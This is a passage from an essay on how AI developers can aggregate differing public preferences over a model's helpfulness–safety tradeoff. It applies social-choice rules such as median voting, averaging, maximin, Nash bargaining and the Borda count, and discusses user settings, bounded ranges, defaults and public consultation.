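Under plurality voting, B wins because it has the most first choices. But 60% of people would rather have C than B, because E's supporters also rank C above B. C would beat each of the other four models in a one-on-one vote, including E by 65% to 35%.

Preferences here are single-peaked, and the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the *median* favourite then wins every pairwise vote. To find it, the developer lines people up by favourite from A to G and takes the middle person's favourite. The first 40% want B and the next 25% want C, so the middle person wants C.

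The median is also hard to manipulate. If E's supporters claim to want G, they are still on the same side of C, so the median does not move. But the median does not reflect how much people care. It would be C even if E's supporters were likely victims of fraud and everyone else had only a mild preference.

With three or more objectives, the models no longer lie along a single line, and there may be no overall winner. Suppose three equal groups rank models X, Y and Z from best to worst. The first group's ranking is X, Y, Z, the second's is Y, Z, X, and the third's is Z, X, Y. Two thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Whoever sets the order of the pairwise votes can decide the winner.

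In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) offered a partial remedy by giving conditions under which no alternative can win a 64% majority against the favourite of the *mean* voter, someone whose preferences are the average of everyone's. This gives some support to averaging weights when there are many objectives, provided the developer requires more than a bare majority to overturn the result.

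### Averages

The average weight on harmful requests across the three groups is 0.44, which selects C. Averaging their exchange rates instead selects D. The rates are 0.25, 0.67 and 3 points of benign requests answered for each point of harmful requests declined, and their average is 1.32. Exchange rates have no upper limit, while weights can't exceed 1, so the people who value safety most have more influence on the average rate than on the average weight.

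Averaging people's weights and averaging their exchange rates both require a judgment about how to compare people. Each person's weights add up to one, so averaging them gives everyone the same total influence, including people who hardly care which model the company deploys. Averaging exchange rates assumes that everyone values an answered benign request equally, although a scientist may need the answer much more than someone asking out of curiosity.

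Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If E's supporters all claimed a weight of 1, the average weight would rise to 0.53 and the developer would choose D, which those supporters prefer to C. A developer who announces this rule in advance should expect some people to exaggerate, especially organised groups.

Asking how strongly people feel is still worthwhile. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based only on people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable requirements for every possible set of rankings. Single-peaked preferences are one way around this. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way is to use more information than rankings, including comparisons of well-being between people. That information is hard to get from people who know how the developer will use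 it.

### The worst-off group and Nash bargaining

Another rule picks the model whose worst-off group has the highest value. C's lowest value is 0.88, for E's supporters, and D's is 0.90, for B's supporters, so the rule selects D. It would still select D if E's supporters were only 1% of the population, because group size does not affect the result.

As with the knee rules, the result depends on how far the family extends. If G, which nobody wants, is removed, F becomes the least favourite model of B's supporters, and D's value to them falls from 0.90 to 0.82. This changes which group seems worse off, and because C's lowest value is still 0.88, the rule now selects C.

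A gentler version sets a floor for every group and then maximizes the average. With all seven models, a floor of 0.85 allows both C and D, and C has the higher average. A floor of 0.89 allows only D. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved that such floors amount to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below them. They tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who compared language-model responses. When they maximized average welfare without floors, some people ended up worse off than if the model had picked between responses at random. Floors prevented this but lowered the average, and most of that loss came from protecting a few people.

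*Nash bargaining* starts from a fallback, which is what everyone gets if they can't agree. Among the models that leave nobody worse off than the fallback, the rule picks the one with the highest product of everyone's gains over it. Doubling one person's utility scale doubles every product and leaves the winner unchanged, so people's utilities don't need a common unit. A model that gives someone almost no gain gets a low product, so the rule favours compromises.

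The choice of fallback can decide the outcome. If the company will keep A unless people agree, B and C are the only models all three groups prefer to A, and C wins. If the fallback is G, D wins. A company's current model is the natural fallback, but using it favors whoever that model already suits.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) object to both the worst-off rule and Nash products when the data consist of choices between responses. Such choices reveal only how much more a person values one response than another. Adding 10 to all of one person's values would not change any of their choices, but it could change who seems worst off. Shirali and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average of people's values avoids this problem, and they favour equal weights. Measuring each person's gain over a fixed fallback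 would also remove the added 10, but the developer would then have to justify the fallback.

### The rule hidden in training

Developers who train a reward model on many people's choices combine those people's preferences, even if nobody chose a rule for combining them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on pooled answers from unrepresentative contractors does not follow society's preferences.

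The hidden rule is close to a *Borda count*, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). A response scores well if people tend to prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. The rule therefore favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. The match with a Borda count is exact only with unlimited data and a reward model that can give any score to any response.

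The Borda count scores each model by the average number of other models that people rank below it. Among the seven models, C scores 4.55 and D scores 4.20. If the developer adds two near-copies of F, D wins by 6.20 to 5.85, because every group prefers D to the copies but E's supporters prefer the copies to C. Halpern and colleagues consider this effect a particular danger for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. Pairwise majority votes avoid it here, because C still beats every other model.

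The Borda count can also choose something that few people want much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The Borda count picks medium summaries, although either extreme has a higher average value to users. A developer cannot calculate that average from anonymous data, because it requires knowing which answers came from the same person or type of person.

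Under Wojtowicz and colleagues' assumptions, pooled training produces a model with the same average effect as picking a random annotator for each request and following that person's choice. They show that such a lottery gives people no reason to lie when everyone answers without error and each person's chance of being picked stays the same from request to request.

For a safety tradeoff, though, a lottery can be a bad compromise. If 40% of conversations went to B, 25% to C and 35% to E, the models would together answer 89.7% of benign requests and decline 86.8% of harmful ones. C alone does better on both. Someone whose harmful request is declined could also start new conversations until one reaches B.

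### Letting users choose

An adjustable model can avoid some of these disputes by letting each user have their own setting. This works well for tone, length or swearing. Someone who picks a blunt assistant does not impose it on anyone else, so there is little reason to combine people's preferences.

Letting users choose a model is riskier when requests could hurt others, because people who intend harm will choose the most permissive one. Suppose people planning fraud send 1,000 requests. If everyone has to use C, it answers 120 of them. If users can choose among all seven models, these people will choose A, which answers 400. That number stays the same even if most honest users choose a safer model.

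Letting users choose also fails E's supporters, who value refusals mainly because of what other people might do with the answers. If they choose E for themselves, their own assistant refuses more of their innocent requests, but they are not protected from a fraudster using A. Shirali and colleagues likewise note that one shared model may be better when a broadly accepted notion of safety matters more than individual preferences.

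Many requests fall between these cases. Advice about drug doses mostly endangers the person who asks, but that person may be a child or may want to drug someone else's drink. A setting for such advice needs some evidence about who is asking, such as an age check. Anthropic's looser safeguards for vetted users follow the same principle.

### Bounded ranges and defaults

A developer can let users choose a model within a shared limit. If users may pick any model from C to E, the most useful one available to fraudsters is C. Supporters of C and E can pick their favourites, and supporters of B can pick a model worth 0.99 to them. Extending the range to B would give B's supporters the remaining 0.01 but raise the number of fraud requests answered from 120 to 220. In this example, the limited range is clearly better than free choice.

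The developer still chooses one bound for everyone, so the dispute about how to combine preferences now applies to the permissive end of the range. The developer should set that end by the harm it allows, using the limits and estimates described earlier, rather than by how many users would enjoy it. The cautious end needs less restriction because a user who chooses E mostly inconveniences themselves. The exception is an employer or school that chooses E for other people.

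Developers also have to choose a default, because some users will never open the settings. For a purely personal matter, the best default depends on how easy it is to change. If B, C and E were three levels of formality with the same shares of supporters and the same values, starting everyone at B would give more people their first choice than any other default. B makes sense if changing the setting takes one tap and everyone knows about it. If most people never change it, C is better, because it is worth at least 0.88 to every group, while B is worth only 0.58 to E's supporters.

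### Public input

People who never use a model have no settings to change, so their preferences count only if someone asks for them. A company that surveys only its customers is therefore deciding whose interests count. Including nonusers could easily change the result. If a survey of users gives the shares above but a survey of the whole public finds that 55% prefer E, the median moves from C to E.

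*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats the division of a feedback budget between groups as a welfare question in itself. A random sample of 1,000 people would contain about 10 from a group that makes up 1% of the population, far too few to set a floor for that group. The developer would have to recruit more people from the group, then reduce their weight in the average so that the group does not count for more than its share.

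The argument against relying on the public is that the questions are hard. Bosri and colleagues found that some participants believed automated systems make purely factual decisions, and they warn that human oversight can be risky when people don't understand what they are assessing. In a study by Luo and colleagues, eight of the 18 participants found the tool for comparing measures mentally demanding, but the participants could still give reasons for their choices and discuss them with others.

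The public is better able to judge which harms matter most and what protection each group should have than to choose exact weights for the objectives. A developer could ask a representative panel to compare a few models within a safe range, showing them each model's error counts and sample responses written in the same style. Experts would estimate how much damage the harmful answers might do, and the panel would judge how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent it.

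Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and floors has considerable power, and leave open who that should be. Ordinary training gives the same power, less visibly, to whoever recruits the annotators. Before collecting any answers, a company can limit its own influence by publishing the rule, the fallback and the list of people it will consult. Otherwise, someone who has seen the preferences of these three groups could get B, C or D just by choosing the rule.
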